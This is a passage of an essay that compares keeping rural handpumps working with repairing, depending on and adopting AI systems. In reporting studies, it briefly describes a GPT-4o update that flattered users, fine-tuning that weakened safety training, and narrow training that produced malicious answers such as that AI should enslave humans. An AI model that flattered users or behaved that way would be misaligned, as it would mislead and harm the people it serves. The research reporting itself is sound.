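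Money and parts also mattered in a much larger set of records, the 21,997 Afridev handpumps analysed in *Barriers to handpump serviceability in Malawi* (Truslove, Coulson and colleagues, 2020). Where villagers paid a monthly fee, 68% of the fifteen-year-old pumps were fully working, compared with 43% where they paid nothing. Pumps with spare parts on site were also less likely to have broken or worn components. Fees may not explain the whole gap, since villages that can collect money every month are probably richer and better organised, and people are more willing to pay for a pump that works.

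### The Bush Pump

*The Zimbabwe Bush Pump* (Mol and de Laet, 2000) makes the strongest case for adaptable design. It argues that Zimbabwe's own handpump is an appropriate technology because of its "fluidity", and that an object people can adapt, with no sharp boundary between working and not working, may do better in difficult places than a more rigid one.

*Fluid technologies* (Redfield, 2016) summarises the details that Mol and de Laet admired in the pump. It fits many kinds of well and can serve up to 250 people. Its steel and wood outlast plastic, and it tolerates improvised repairs. The villagers who will use it help to choose the site and drill the hole. Its designer, Peter Morgan, never patented it or claimed to own it, and Mol and de Laet thought this had helped it spread. The group responsible for it can also change, from a whole village to a few families.

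They added that the pump depends on such a group and will fail without maintenance. Redfield points out that they also took for granted a confident new state that was actively providing for its villages, and Zimbabwe's later history was much less happy. In figures Foster and colleagues collected for 2014 to 2017, 28% of handpumps in six Zimbabwean provinces were out of order, slightly more than the regional average. The figures don't distinguish Bush Pumps from other types, and a less forgiving pump might have fared worse over the same years. But they give no sign that a good design protected Zimbabwe from the breakdowns common in the region.

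### Paying someone to mend it

The time a pump spends out of order depends on two things:

share of the year out of order = breakdowns per year × average days to repair ÷ 365.

A pump that breaks down twice a year and waits 45 days for each repair is out of order for a quarter of the year. If a mechanic fixes it within two days, that falls to about 1%. To match this with repairs still taking 45 days, designers would have to build a pump that broke down only once every eleven years.

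Communities pay the Kenyan company FundiFix regular fees, and its technicians guarantee quick repairs, using sensors on the pumps to help them spot breakdowns. This resembles insurance, because many villages share the cost of the few large repairs that happen in any one month. UPGro's *Sustainable Rural Water Services for All in Sub-Saharan Africa*, a briefing from a British-funded research programme, reports that time out of order fell from months to a few days. *Professionalized maintenance of rural water services* (Foster and Gladstone, 2022) reports that repairs in Kitui County took two days or less on average under professional maintenance, compared with one to two months under community management. FundiFix had more than 80,000 registered and paying users by 2020, according to UPGro's *Affordable maintenance and repair* (2020).

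The communities chose to join, so they may have been keener or better able to pay than their neighbours, but a difference between a month and two days is too large for this to be the main explanation. Funding is a more serious problem. Across five such services in Africa, including FundiFix, users paid only a little over a quarter of the cost of repairs in 2018, and governments and donors had to cover the rest. UPGro also warns that fewer than half of eligible communities may sign up, even if the company promises repairs within four days.

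Preventive maintenance can also help. In March 2026, Chengcheng Zhai and four other management researchers described their modelling study in an article for The Conversation, which allAfrica republished as *Handpumps Bring Water to Rural African Communities, but Many Are Broken*. The study covered 3,584 pumps that three charities maintained in Ethiopia, Malawi and the Central African Republic. The model used past breakdowns to estimate when each pump was likely to fail, then planned the mechanics' visits. The study's abstract, published under the title *Keep the Water Flowing*, reports an average reduction in downtime of 41.4%, ranging from 7.1% to 61.9%, often for little or no extra logistics cost.

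These results come from a model, and the charities had not yet tried the new schedules when the article appeared. The results also concern visits that charities pay for, so they don't show that villagers could afford the visits themselves. Many charities spend money on call centres and monitoring, but Zhai and colleagues' most useful finding may be that more information was of limited value to an organisation trying to save money. It would do better to improve its supply of parts and get repair teams to the right pumps.

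Being able to mend a tool is only a small part of keeping it in use. Someone also needs to have the money and parts, and to see the repair as their job. An open-weight model can be repairable in the way an Afridev handpump is, and can stay faulty for the same reasons the pumps do.

### Five steps in repairing a model

Repairing an AI system takes five steps: noticing a fault, finding its cause, changing the model or its surroundings, testing for new faults, and either putting the changed system into use or going back to the old one. A user's options at each step depend on how much the developer has released. A hosted model runs on the supplier's computers, and customers reach it over the internet. Users of an open-weight model have its parameters. A few developers also publish the training data. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the data for its Olmo models, along with the training code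 and copies of the model saved partway through training.

| Step | Hosted model | Open-weight model | Training data also published |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Notice the fault** | Collect wrong answers, though the supplier may change the model in the meantime | Collect wrong answers from a copy that stays the same | The same |
| **Find the cause** | Vary the question, or ask the supplier | Also examine activity inside the model | Also search the training text |
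| **Make a change** | Change the instructions, documents or permissions, and retrain if the supplier offers it | Also retrain the parameters directly | Also correct the data and repeat some of the training |
| **Test for new faults** | Rerun saved cases | Also compare the old and new models internally | Also check whether the test questions were in the training data |
| **Redeploy or roll back** | Choose among versions the supplier still offers | Reinstall a saved copy | Also restart from a copy saved during training |

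The first step is harder with a model than with a pump. Villagers know at once when no water comes, but a model usually answers whether or not it is right. A clinic that checks only whether its model responds is using the weakest definition in the Malawi survey. It would learn more if a nurse compared a sample of answers with the drug handbook each week and kept every wrong one. Keeping them costs little, and the clinic will need them again for the fourth step. But they will be no more useful than the charities' call centres if nobody has time to act on them.

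### Finding the cause

A mechanic can take a pump apart and see the hole in the pipe, and a programmer can run ordinary software one line at a time until something goes wrong. Faults in a language model are harder to find because it has billions of parameters, none of them labelled with the drug or the dose it affects. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the home page for the company's research on the insides of models, says of large language models that "nobody really knows how they work internally".

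Users of a hosted model can still learn something about a fault by experiment. Suppose the clinic's model recommends ten times the right dose of a medicine. If the error disappears when a nurse types the generic name instead of the brand name, the model may be confusing two brands that sound alike. She could ask the model why it made the mistake, but its explanation would be more generated text and might be wrong too.

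Someone with a model's parameters can look inside it. Interpretability researchers record the model's internal activity and try to break it down into features, patterns that correspond to recognisable things such as a city, a coding error or a tone of voice. They can then strengthen or suppress a feature to see whether the model's behaviour changes. Few clinics will have the skill to do this, and finding a feature doesn't always show how to fix the fault. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, used a standard method to trace where a model stored particular facts, and found that knowing the location was almost no help in choosing where to alter the model to change a fact.

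Researchers have been working on that gap. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for May 2026, Goel, Kauvar and Turner report that a feature's connections to later parts of the model help predict whether adjusting the feature will steer behaviour. They present this as an early, informal result.

Leading teams have become less ambitious about explaining whole models. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda said his team had moved towards problems in current models where it can test whether a method helps. Anthropic's team made a similar change on 3 December 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey wrote that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, and that the team would concentrate on safety work likely to be useful within eighteen months. The team's most promising tools translate a model's internal activity into text.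 Anthropic already uses monitors based on these tools in its products, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

This is encouraging for detecting faults, but less so for finding their cause. A monitor that flags a suspicious answer can be useful without identifying what produced it, just as a FundiFix sensor can show that a pump has stopped without locating the crack. Anthropic's team also has access and expertise that the company's customers don't, so the clinic would benefit only through the supplier.

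Published training data offers another way to diagnose faults. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that takes an Olmo model's answer and finds, within seconds, passages in its training text that match it word for word. If the wrong dose appears in a badly scanned leaflet, a nurse could recognise the problem without knowing anything about features. This is the one kind of diagnosis that requires more knowledge of medicine than of AI, though a match doesn't prove that the leaflet caused the error, and many errors will have no exact match.

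### Repairs that cause new faults

The safest repairs usually don't change the model. The clinic could supply the correct page of the drug handbook with each question, or add a few lines of ordinary software that reject any dose above the legal maximum. Both work with a hosted model, and the clinic can undo them in a minute. The software check also works when nobody knows why the model suggested an overdose. But it only catches faults that somebody has thought to describe, and a dose below the maximum can still be wrong for a child.

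If that isn't enough, the clinic can have the model fine-tuned, which means trained further on examples of the answers it should give. Fine-tuning often fixes the targeted fault, but it also adjusts parameters that the model uses for other things. In experiments on models from 2023 to 2025, researchers found several kinds of side effects.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, found that a model learned new facts slowly during fine-tuning and, as it learned them, became more likely to make up answers to other questions. A clinic that fine-tuned its model on this year's new medicines might therefore get worse answers about the old ones.

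Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safety training by accident. (People can remove it on purpose from an open-weight model, which is a problem of enforcement.) In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on an ordinary set of instructions and helpful replies, with nothing harmful in it. The share of harmful requests the model complied with rose from under 6% to more than 30%.

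In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of coding requests and replies, where the replies contained code with security holes and didn't mention them. On selected questions unrelated to code, the model then gave malicious or alarming answers about 20% of the time, including that AI should enslave humans. The effect did not appear when the requests in the training examples said that the insecure code was for a class. The study tested deliberately bad training, so it provides little evidence of how often an honest repair goes wrong, but it does show that narrow training can change a model's behavior on unrelated subjects.

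That fault also turned out to be fixable. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), researchers at OpenAI compared models before and after such training and found an internal feature, associated with morally dubious characters, that largely controlled the behaviour. They restored normal behaviour by fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples. This is one of the best cases so far of researchers diagnosing and repairing a fault inside a model. However, they knew what had caused the fault, which a clinic usually won't know.

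Gentler fine-tuning methods do less damage but may repair less. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) compared ordinary fine-tuning with LoRA, a popular method that leaves the original parameters fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. The models they trained with LoRA kept more of their other abilities but learned less of the new material.

All this makes the fourth step essential. Suppose the clinic's model answers 5,000 questions a month and gets 20 wrong because of the confused brand names. Fine-tuning corrects all 20 but spoils 1% of the previously correct answers, about 50 a month. Staff who rechecked only the brand names would call the repair a success. If they also reran 30 randomly chosen old questions, they would have about a one in four chance of seeing a new error. With 300 questions, the chance rises to about 95% (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰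 ≈ 0.95).

### Who does the work

OpenAI went through most of these steps in public in April 2025, after an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter its users and endorse bad ideas. The company explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had passed its automated tests and that early users had seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update on 25 April. Within days, users were posting examples of the problem. OpenAI first changed the model's standing instructions, then began restoring the previous version on 28 April. It suspected that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened another signal that had limited flattery.

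A three-day repair is about what FundiFix promises, and most people who run their own model would have taken much longer. ChatGPT's users noticed the fault but could only complain, and their complaints mattered because there were millions of them. A mistake that affects only forty clinics in one language might go unfixed for months, because the supplier has little reason to hurry. Suppliers also withdraw old versions, so users eventually can't roll back.

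A clinic with an open-weight model can keep the old version for as long as it can store the file, but it is much less likely to have anyone who can do the repair. Hiring a specialist for one fault would be expensive, as it was for a village to hire a crew to lift one pipe. A group of clinics could instead pay a shared service to maintain the same model, under a contract that sets a maximum repair time. The service could build up a set of test cases and spread the cost of difficult repairs. Colin found that using only a few types of pump made it easier for people to learn repairs and for shops to stock parts, and a shared model would have similar advantages. But every clinic would also get the same fault at the same time, so the service should try each change in a few clinics first.

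Users of the African repair services covered only a quarter of the services' costs. If the same were true of an AI repair service, it would need a subsidy from a health ministry or a donor, and somebody would have to renew that subsidy every year. The clinic should find out who would do so before it installs the model. Zhai and colleagues note that many aid programmes run for only one or two years and favour new projects over maintenance.

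### Using AI to repair other software

AI agents have made some other tools easier to repair. Companies usually sell programs without the source code, the readable version that programmers write and edit, and volunteers used to spend years reconstructing it for a single video game. 404 Media reported in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down...* that by October 2026 hobbyists were using AI to do much of this work. TechSpot explained that same month in *Decompilation on Steroids* that the task suits agents because a computer can automatically check the reconstructed program against the original.

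Most of the leading agents would do badly on repairability because they run on hosted models that users can't open or alter. But a person can use one to recover the source code of a program whose maker has gone out of business, and then fix the program without the agent. For a clinic that depends on twenty-year-old software for its patient records, this could be more useful than a repairable chatbot. The law on recovering code this way is unclear, particularly when people use the same methods to copy products that are still on sale.

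The method won't do the same for the models themselves, because a model's parameters have no readable source code for an agent to reconstruct.

One of the hobbyists' main sites, decomp.dev, announced on 15 October that it was closing because AI had broken the social side of the work. The volunteers had learned how the games worked by rebuilding them slowly and checking one another's code. Someone who gets the same code from an AI agent in a week can alter the game, but may need the agent again if the alteration goes wrong.

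## Dependence: whether users can do without the system or its supplier

A hobbyist who needs an AI agent to alter a game can always choose not to alter it. Illich was more worried about tools that people can no longer refuse. He called this a radical monopoly, and distinguished it from the dominance of one brand. If Coca-Cola were the only soft drink on sale in Nicaragua, a thirsty person could still drink water or beer. The monopoly would be radical only if people had nothing but Coke to quench their thirst.

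His main example was the car. He wrote that cars had practically ruled out travel on foot or by bicycle in Los Angeles. Highways cut through neighbourhoods and create distances that people need cars to cross. It makes no difference to a pedestrian whether the traffic consists of Fords or Chevrolets. He observed that many more people are against cars than are against driving them. Drivers have little reason to stop, because one car fewer hardly changes a city.

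Competition doesn't end a radical monopoly and may strengthen it. Illich argued that when consumers win safer and more durable cars, society comes to depend on cars even more, which makes life harder for anyone who would rather walk.

Something similar could happen with AI. Suppose most jobseekers start using AI to write their applications, and an employer that used to receive 50 for each post now receives 2,000. The employer buys software to sort them, and the software happens to favour letters like those AI writes. An applicant who writes her own letter now has little chance, and competition among ten AI companies would not improve her chances.

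One clinic can't tell whether a whole society is heading that way, but it can test how much it depends on a supplier and on infrastructure, and how much its staff rely on the tool instead of their own skill. It may do well on one test and badly on another, as the example of a model running on the clinic's own laptop shows.

| Dependence on | Test | Result for a model on the clinic's laptop |
|---|---|---|
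| **A supplier** | Can work go on if the supplier withdraws the service or raises the price? | Yes, with the copy it already has |
| **Infrastructure** | Can work go on without new chips, power or a connection? | Yes without a connection, but only until the battery runs out |
| **The tool in place of skill** | How well do the staff work without it? | Possibly no better than with a hosted model |

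### When a supplier withdraws a model

Suppliers have withdrawn hosted models several times, sometimes at short notice. In March 2023 OpenAI gave users about three days' warning that it would shut down Codex, a model that wrote code. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan pointed out that about a hundred academic papers had used Codex, and that other researchers would be unable to repeat the work. OpenAI then agreed to keep the model available to researchers.

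In August 2025 OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5. Some users had built their working routines around the older model, and others had come to think of it as a friend. After users complained loudly, OpenAI restored the model for paying customers within days, but withdrew it from ChatGPT again in February 2026.

A user can also lose a model because of a quarrel between two companies. In June 2025 Windsurf, which sold a coding tool, lost most of its direct access to Anthropic's Claude models with less than five days' notice, after reports that OpenAI was going to buy Windsurf. The company had to look for capacity elsewhere and stopped offering those models to its free users. In the same month another coding tool, Cursor, changed what its $20 monthly plan covered. Some subscribers used up their allowance much sooner than they expected, and Cursor later apologised and offered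 refunds.

Most of these users had alternatives. A programmer could switch to a rival model the same afternoon. The lasting losses were of things specific to one model, such as the exact behaviour an experiment had measured or a manner people had grown fond of. A clinic can limit such losses by keeping its instructions and documents in its own files and trying its saved test cases on a rival model once or twice a year. It should also ask whose model its software vendor uses, since the vendor may have no more control over the supply than Windsurf had. If a donor pays for the subscription, the clinic depends on the donor too.

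### Chips in somebody else's data centre

For most users, dependence on infrastructure means that a power cut or a broken internet connection can stop them from using the system. AI developers also depend on chips, and the American government showed in November 2026 that access to them can change quickly.

Chinese companies that could not import Nvidia's best chips had been renting them in data centres abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the new rule is meant to stop companies from getting round the existing restrictions in this way. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains how the rule works. Since 19 November, anyone supplying advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides a significant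 amount of computing to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", equivalent to roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Linked data centres that work as one are counted together, so an operator can't stay below the threshold by spreading a customer's computing across several buildings. Data centres that already provided this much computing have 90 days to get a licence.

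According to The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*, Moonshot, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, dropped its plan to use Nvidia chips in an Indonesian data centre in the same week that the government announced the rule. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months and expects the gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. This forecast comes from unnamed people familiar with the matter, who made it while Moonshot still had some of that computing.

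Many of Moonshot's models are open-weight, so a clinic that had downloaded one would keep it whatever happened in Indonesia, and would only have to wait longer for the next one. Customers who use the models through Moonshot's own service are more exposed, because the company may have to split a smaller supply of chips between serving them and training new models.

Another Chinese developer, Z.AI, depended on its competitors' products. The Business Times attributes the delay of Z.AI's next flagship model partly to better safeguards against distillation, which means training a model on a more capable model's answers. OpenAI and Anthropic had been making distillation harder. Meanwhile, Z.AI released a smaller model with a new design, which it says matches models about three or four times the size. If that is right, the company depended less on scale than its plans suggested, and might not have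 found this out so soon without the shortage.

### Learning with an answer machine

Dependence that replaces a skill is harder to notice, because nothing stops working until somebody takes the tool away. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested almost the same situation as the imaginary homework helper whose users stop practising algebra. Students in their school experiment practised mathematics with AI and then took a test without it. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* describes a randomised trial at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023, with nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms. The students had four 90-minute sessions on topics that made up about 15% of the course.

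One group practised with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4. Another used a tutor version of the same model, which gave hints without giving away the answer, and a third had no AI. KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* gives the results relative to the students without AI:

| | Practice problems solved | Test without AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary chatbot** | 48% more | 17% lower score |
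| **Tutor version** | 127% more | About the same score |

A student who would otherwise have scored 60 marks would score about 50 after practising with the ordinary chatbot. Bastani and colleagues think students used it as a crutch, which fits the students' good practice scores and poor test scores. The tutor version removed nearly all this harm. Students using it solved more than twice as many practice problems as students who worked alone, but their test scores gave no evidence that they had learned more. A company that judged both products by practice scores would have considered both successful.

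The trial was large and randomised, so it is good evidence about what happens over a few lessons. It can't show whether students would learn to use the chatbot more sensibly over several years, or whether the lost marks would matter to someone who always had one. The result is consistent with Shen and Tamkin's experiments on programmers learning a new library.

*Unlocking potential in underachieving learners*, a 2026 study of tutoring for disadvantaged students, also supports withholding answers. It concludes that AI can help students manage their own learning if it is not allowed to give answers and focuses on strategy and reflection. The programme also had rules about safety and about when to escalate a problem, so it is hard to know how much the ban on answers contributed.

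### Experienced doctors

Students in a mathematics class are still learning a skill. The evidence that AI weakens skills people already have is less secure, and most of the debate concerns colonoscopy. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, while AI software marks suspicious spots on the screen.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies by 19 doctors at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced AI. Each doctor had already performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The centres were in a trial that switched the AI on for some days and off for others, so the researchers could see how the doctors worked without it.

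Before they started using AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients. Afterwards, they did so in 22.4% of patients on days without AI, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and in 25.3% on days with AI.

Oddly, the doctors did no better with AI than they had before it was introduced. Perhaps they had stopped searching as carefully and the software made up only part of the loss. But something else may have lowered detection whether or not they were using AI. The centres performed 1,382 examinations in the second period, compared with 795 in the first, because Poland had suspended its screening programme and they were taking more patients from the waiting list. Doctors with nearly twice as many patients may have hurried, and the study did not record how long they spent looking. The patients had also changed, although the drop remained after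 the researchers adjusted for age and sex. Detection of advanced adenomas, which matter most, did not fall.

A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 found no such loss (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The measure was the share of patients in whom they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

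| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Less experienced doctors** | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| **Experienced doctors** | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The only significant change was the rise among less experienced doctors while they had AI. For experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times the odds before (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). This is consistent with a modest loss, but not with one as large as the Polish study's best estimate of 0.69. The comparison is rough because the Norwegian measure leaves out small growths, which a less attentive doctor would be most likely to miss.

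Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days of the same weeks, and may have been waiting for prompts that didn't come. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Any loss might therefore come from a habit of waiting for prompts, which fades once people know they are working without AI. This is plausible, and it would be good news for a clinic whose supplier closed permanently. An unexpected outage would be more dangerous, because the staff would still have the habit.

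Sánchez's (2026) review of AI and medical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, classes the Polish finding as a signal, a result that rests on one study or a weak design and needs further testing. That seems right. There is stronger evidence that AI can prevent people from learning a skill than that it can make experts lose one, and trainees are probably most at risk.

### Advice can replace skill too

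None of the systems in these studies was an agent. The chatbot answered questions, the colonoscopy software could only mark the screen, and a person made every decision, as Karnofsky's definition of a tool requires. Users in the school trial still ended up less able to work alone. The Scientist AI could have the same effect, because a person who always looks up a probability gets little practice at estimating one. Its guardrail would not prevent this unless the designers counted loss of skill as a harm, and even then, such a slow loss would be hard to trace to any particular answer.

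In some jobs, an agent may erode skills more than an adviser would, because it takes over the whole task, including the parts that an adviser's user would still practise. But a well-chosen agent can leave a skill intact. If software books appointments while a nurse works out doses, she gets more practice at doses than she would with an adviser that calculated them for her. The assessor should ask which part of the work people have stopped doing, and whether they will ever need to do it themselves.

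Developers can often change that part without making the system less capable. The Turkish tutor ran on the same model as the ordinary chatbot. With a dosing assistant, the nurse could enter her own figure before seeing the system's, then work through any difference with it. This would take a few extra seconds and help her stay in practice, though nobody has yet shown that it works as well for nurses as hints did for students.

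Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter about the Polish study, recommend that trained staff have scheduled periods of work or simulation with the AI switched off. They also recommend that hospitals audit performance with and without AI separately. Neither measure has the experimental support the tutor has, but both are cheap, and a clinic could combine them.

### An exit drill

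An exit drill is a set period in which people do their normal work without the system while somebody records their output and errors. The drill gives them practice and shows how well the clinic copes.

The clinic should first decide which loss to simulate. To test its dependence on a supplier, it can block that company's service and let staff use a substitute. Turning off the router tests its dependence on the internet connection. Testing the staff's own skill requires taking every AI system away from them. Because this could harm patients, the AI can keep running where staff can't see it, while a supervisor compares its answers with the staff's decisions before any patient leaves with a prescription. Very risky work should be tested in a simulation instead.

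It also needs figures from before it installed the system. In the Polish study, somebody who compared only the days with AI (25.3%) and without it (22.4%) would have concluded that the software was helping. The earlier figure of 28.4% suggests that the doctors may have been better off without the software, or at least that the benefit was not what it seemed.

Suppose a clinic has these figures, including the results of a one-week drill:

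| | Before AI | With AI | Drill |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Patients a week** | 200 | 260 | 170 |
| **Share of prescriptions with an error** | 4% | 2% | 6% |
| **Errors a week, at one prescription per patient** | 8 | 5.2 | 10.2 |

The staff have become dependent on the system. Without it, they now see 15% fewer patients than they did before they had it, and make 50% more errors per patient. But if the system is down for two weeks a year, the clinic still sees 13,340 patients (50 × 260 + 2 × 170) and makes about 280 errors (50 × 5.2 + 2 × 10.2). Without AI, it would have seen 10,400 patients and made 416 errors. The system would have to be down for about 29 weeks a year before the clinic made as many errors as it used to.

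The annual total doesn't show how an outage affects patients. In each week without the system, 90 patients who expected treatment would have to wait or go elsewhere. If the nearest clinic uses the same supplier, it will be turning people away too. If the supplier closes for good, the clinic will be worse off than before it adopted the system until the staff recover their old speed and accuracy.

One week is enough to reveal a large drop in output but not a change in the error rate. Staff whose true error rate was still 4% could easily make ten errors in 170 prescriptions by chance. To have a good chance of telling 4% from 6%, the clinic would need about 1,900 prescriptions from each period, or eleven weeks of drills. Several clinics could pool their results, or a supervisor could give the staff invented cases that include known traps. The drill is still useful to a clinic that can't do either,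 because it will quickly expose practical problems, such as staff not knowing where the paper forms are.

### Dependence that is worth its cost

Most people depend on specialists and are better off for it. Few could fill a tooth or repair a lift, and making everyone practise both would waste a great deal of time. Van de Sande and colleagues make this argument about medicine, saying that when a tool reliably does part of a job, people practise that part less and attend to something else, as they did with calculators and autopilots. They think this becomes unsafe only if hospitals don't preserve the skills they need when the tool is missing or wrong.

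The benefits can be large. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women in which AI helped radiologists read mammograms. Radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and the reading workload fell by 44%. Some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm, and the trial did not measure deaths. Even so, a health service would need a strong reason to give up these benefits to keep its radiologists in practice.

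People can also rely on AI too little. In another trial that Sánchez reports, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on written diagnostic cases and doctors without it scored 74%, while the model alone scored 92%. Some of the doctors with access would have done better if they had trusted the model more, although its score probably overstates how well it would diagnose real patients, whose cases are less tidy than written ones.

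Illich accepted specialists but objected when they had a monopoly of understanding. He thought a person could fully understand what a goldsmith does without being able to do it, and that people who aren't cooks can still know how to prepare food. By that standard, a nurse may let software calculate doses as long as she knows what the calculation is for and would notice a result that was ten times too high.

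The comparison between an AI system and a human specialist is weakest on two points. If one dentist retires, the others keep working, whereas a fault at an AI supplier can affect all of its customers at once. Dentists also train their successors, so the skill survives even though most people lack it, but an AI company has no particular reason to keep human radiologists in practice. A health service that relies on AI could pay some radiologists to keep reading mammograms unaided and to teach others, and count their salaries as part of the system's cost.

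## Adoption: whether people will choose the tool over an agent

Keeping radiologists in practice costs money, and a hospital that doesn't do it will look cheaper, at least until something goes wrong. Most of the measures that keep an AI system under its users' control, or make it easy to repair or leave, also cost money. People will pay for them only if they want the tool more than the alternatives. The appropriate technology movement often misjudged what people wanted, and the best-documented case involved a farm implement.

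### Perfected yet rejected

A wheeled toolcarrier is a steel frame on two wheels that a pair of oxen pulls. The farmer usually rides on it and can attach a plough, seeder, weeder or cart body. It seemed to be what Schumacher had asked for, since it was far more productive than a hoe and far cheaper than a tractor. *Animal-Drawn Wheeled Tool Carrier*, a 1985 paper by some of its promoters, described it as "an appropriate mechanization".

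Starkey, in *Perfected yet rejected* (1988), traced the toolcarrier through three decades and more than thirty countries. Engineers developed at least 50 designs, and factories made about 10,000 toolcarriers between 1956 and 1986. Farmers used a negligible number of them for several jobs over several years. Most owners abandoned the machine or used it only as a cart. It was a poor cart because the features that let it do other jobs made it heavier and more expensive than an ordinary one.

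The Technical Centre for Agricultural and Rural Cooperation's *Perfected yet rejected* (1988), a news item about the study, called toolcarriers "an engineering success, but a farming failure". On research stations they ploughed, sowed and weeded with great precision, but on farms they were expensive, heavy, hard to turn and tedious to convert from one job to the next. They were also riskier, presumably because one broken axle could leave a farmer without a plough, weeder or transport. For the same money or less, he could often buy separate implements that did each job at least as well.

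Starkey found that farmers had been rejecting toolcarriers since the early 1960s. Yet in 1986 most researchers and aid workers still believed that large numbers of farmers in some other country had adopted them. Nearly all the published reports came from research stations, or from economic models that assumed good prices and easy credit. *Animal Drawn Multi-Purpose Tool Carriers* (1982), for instance, mentioned successful adoption in a few West African countries and promising results from new work. The 1985 paper, by contrast, acknowledged that toolcarriers had not saved enough time to justify the heavy investment, but expressed hope that they would do better as part of new farming systems.

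Starkey thought that more open discussion and more involvement by farmers could have prevented the repeated disappointments. A decade later, Wanders and Stevens took up this advice in *Technology transfer and on-farm evaluation of animal powered equipment*. They recommended developing cheap, durable and less perfect equipment together with the farmers who would use it.

Involving farmers might also have shown researchers which alternatives they had overlooked. In the Ethiopian highlands, many families owned only one ox, and trials at research stations suggested that one ox with a special yoke could plough a field. About 1,200 farmers then tried the yoke at home. Almost all of them went back to pairing their ox with a neighbour's for ploughing, and fewer than 5% used the single yoke even for lighter work. The researchers had compared one ox with two without considering that farmers could borrow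 the second.

The toolcarrier was more ambitious than the tools farmers chose over it. Farmers in Senegal bought about 340,000 simple toolbars between 1958 and 1980, but only about 8,500 of a heavier, more versatile frame that cost about twice as much. This is mildly encouraging for Drexler's proposal to offer many task-specific AI services instead of one general agent. The comparison is limited because a farmer had to unbolt a plough to fit a seeder, whereas someone using a general AI system can change jobs by typing a sentence.

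### The pump that sold

Paul Polak, founder of International Development Enterprises, had his own explanation for the toolcarrier's failure. In *The Death of Appropriate Technology I*, Polak (2010) recalls sitting on a plane about twenty years earlier next to a young engineer who was designing one for African farmers. When Polak asked what it would cost, the engineer had no idea but thought it was an interesting question.

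Polak thought this explained the fate of the whole movement. Well-meaning tinkerers had led it, but it needed entrepreneurs who started from a price poor customers could afford. As far as he knew, only a handful of its tools had reached more than 10,000 people.

He contrasted this record with the treadle pump, which a farmer works by stepping up and down on two levers to draw water from a shallow well. His organisation's version sold for $25, including the well, and people bought more than 2.5 million of them. Its supporters claimed each pump raised a very poor household's income by about $100 a year. If so, a household earned back the price in three months.

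The pump is a weaker example of entrepreneurs beating tinkerers than Polak suggests, because it came from a charity's workshop. The charity, RDRS, started making the pumps in northern Bangladesh in 1980, according to the World Bank's water and sanitation programme (WSP 2000). It halved the price with a subsidy, employed some 200 extension workers to promote the pump, and helped to finance four private workshops. By 1984 sales had reached about 7,000. Polak's organisation later helped to build networks of makers, dealers and installers, according to Engineering for Change, which publishes reviews of such products. The low price clearly mattered, but so did having somebody nearby to sell the pump and sink the well.

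Some buyers also replaced the treadle pump when they could. In a West African study, about a tenth of the farmers who had adopted treadle pumps had switched to motor pumps. In 2024, Engineering for Change found no evidence that Polak's organisation still promoted the treadle pump, since it had turned to solar pumps and other irrigation equipment. Schumacher would have had no reason to mind, because a family that can afford a motor is less poor than it was. The same pattern would be a failure for tool AI, because its supporters want people to stop at the tool. A good advisory tool that teaches a company to trust AI may prepare it to buy an agent.

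### A stove that was almost free

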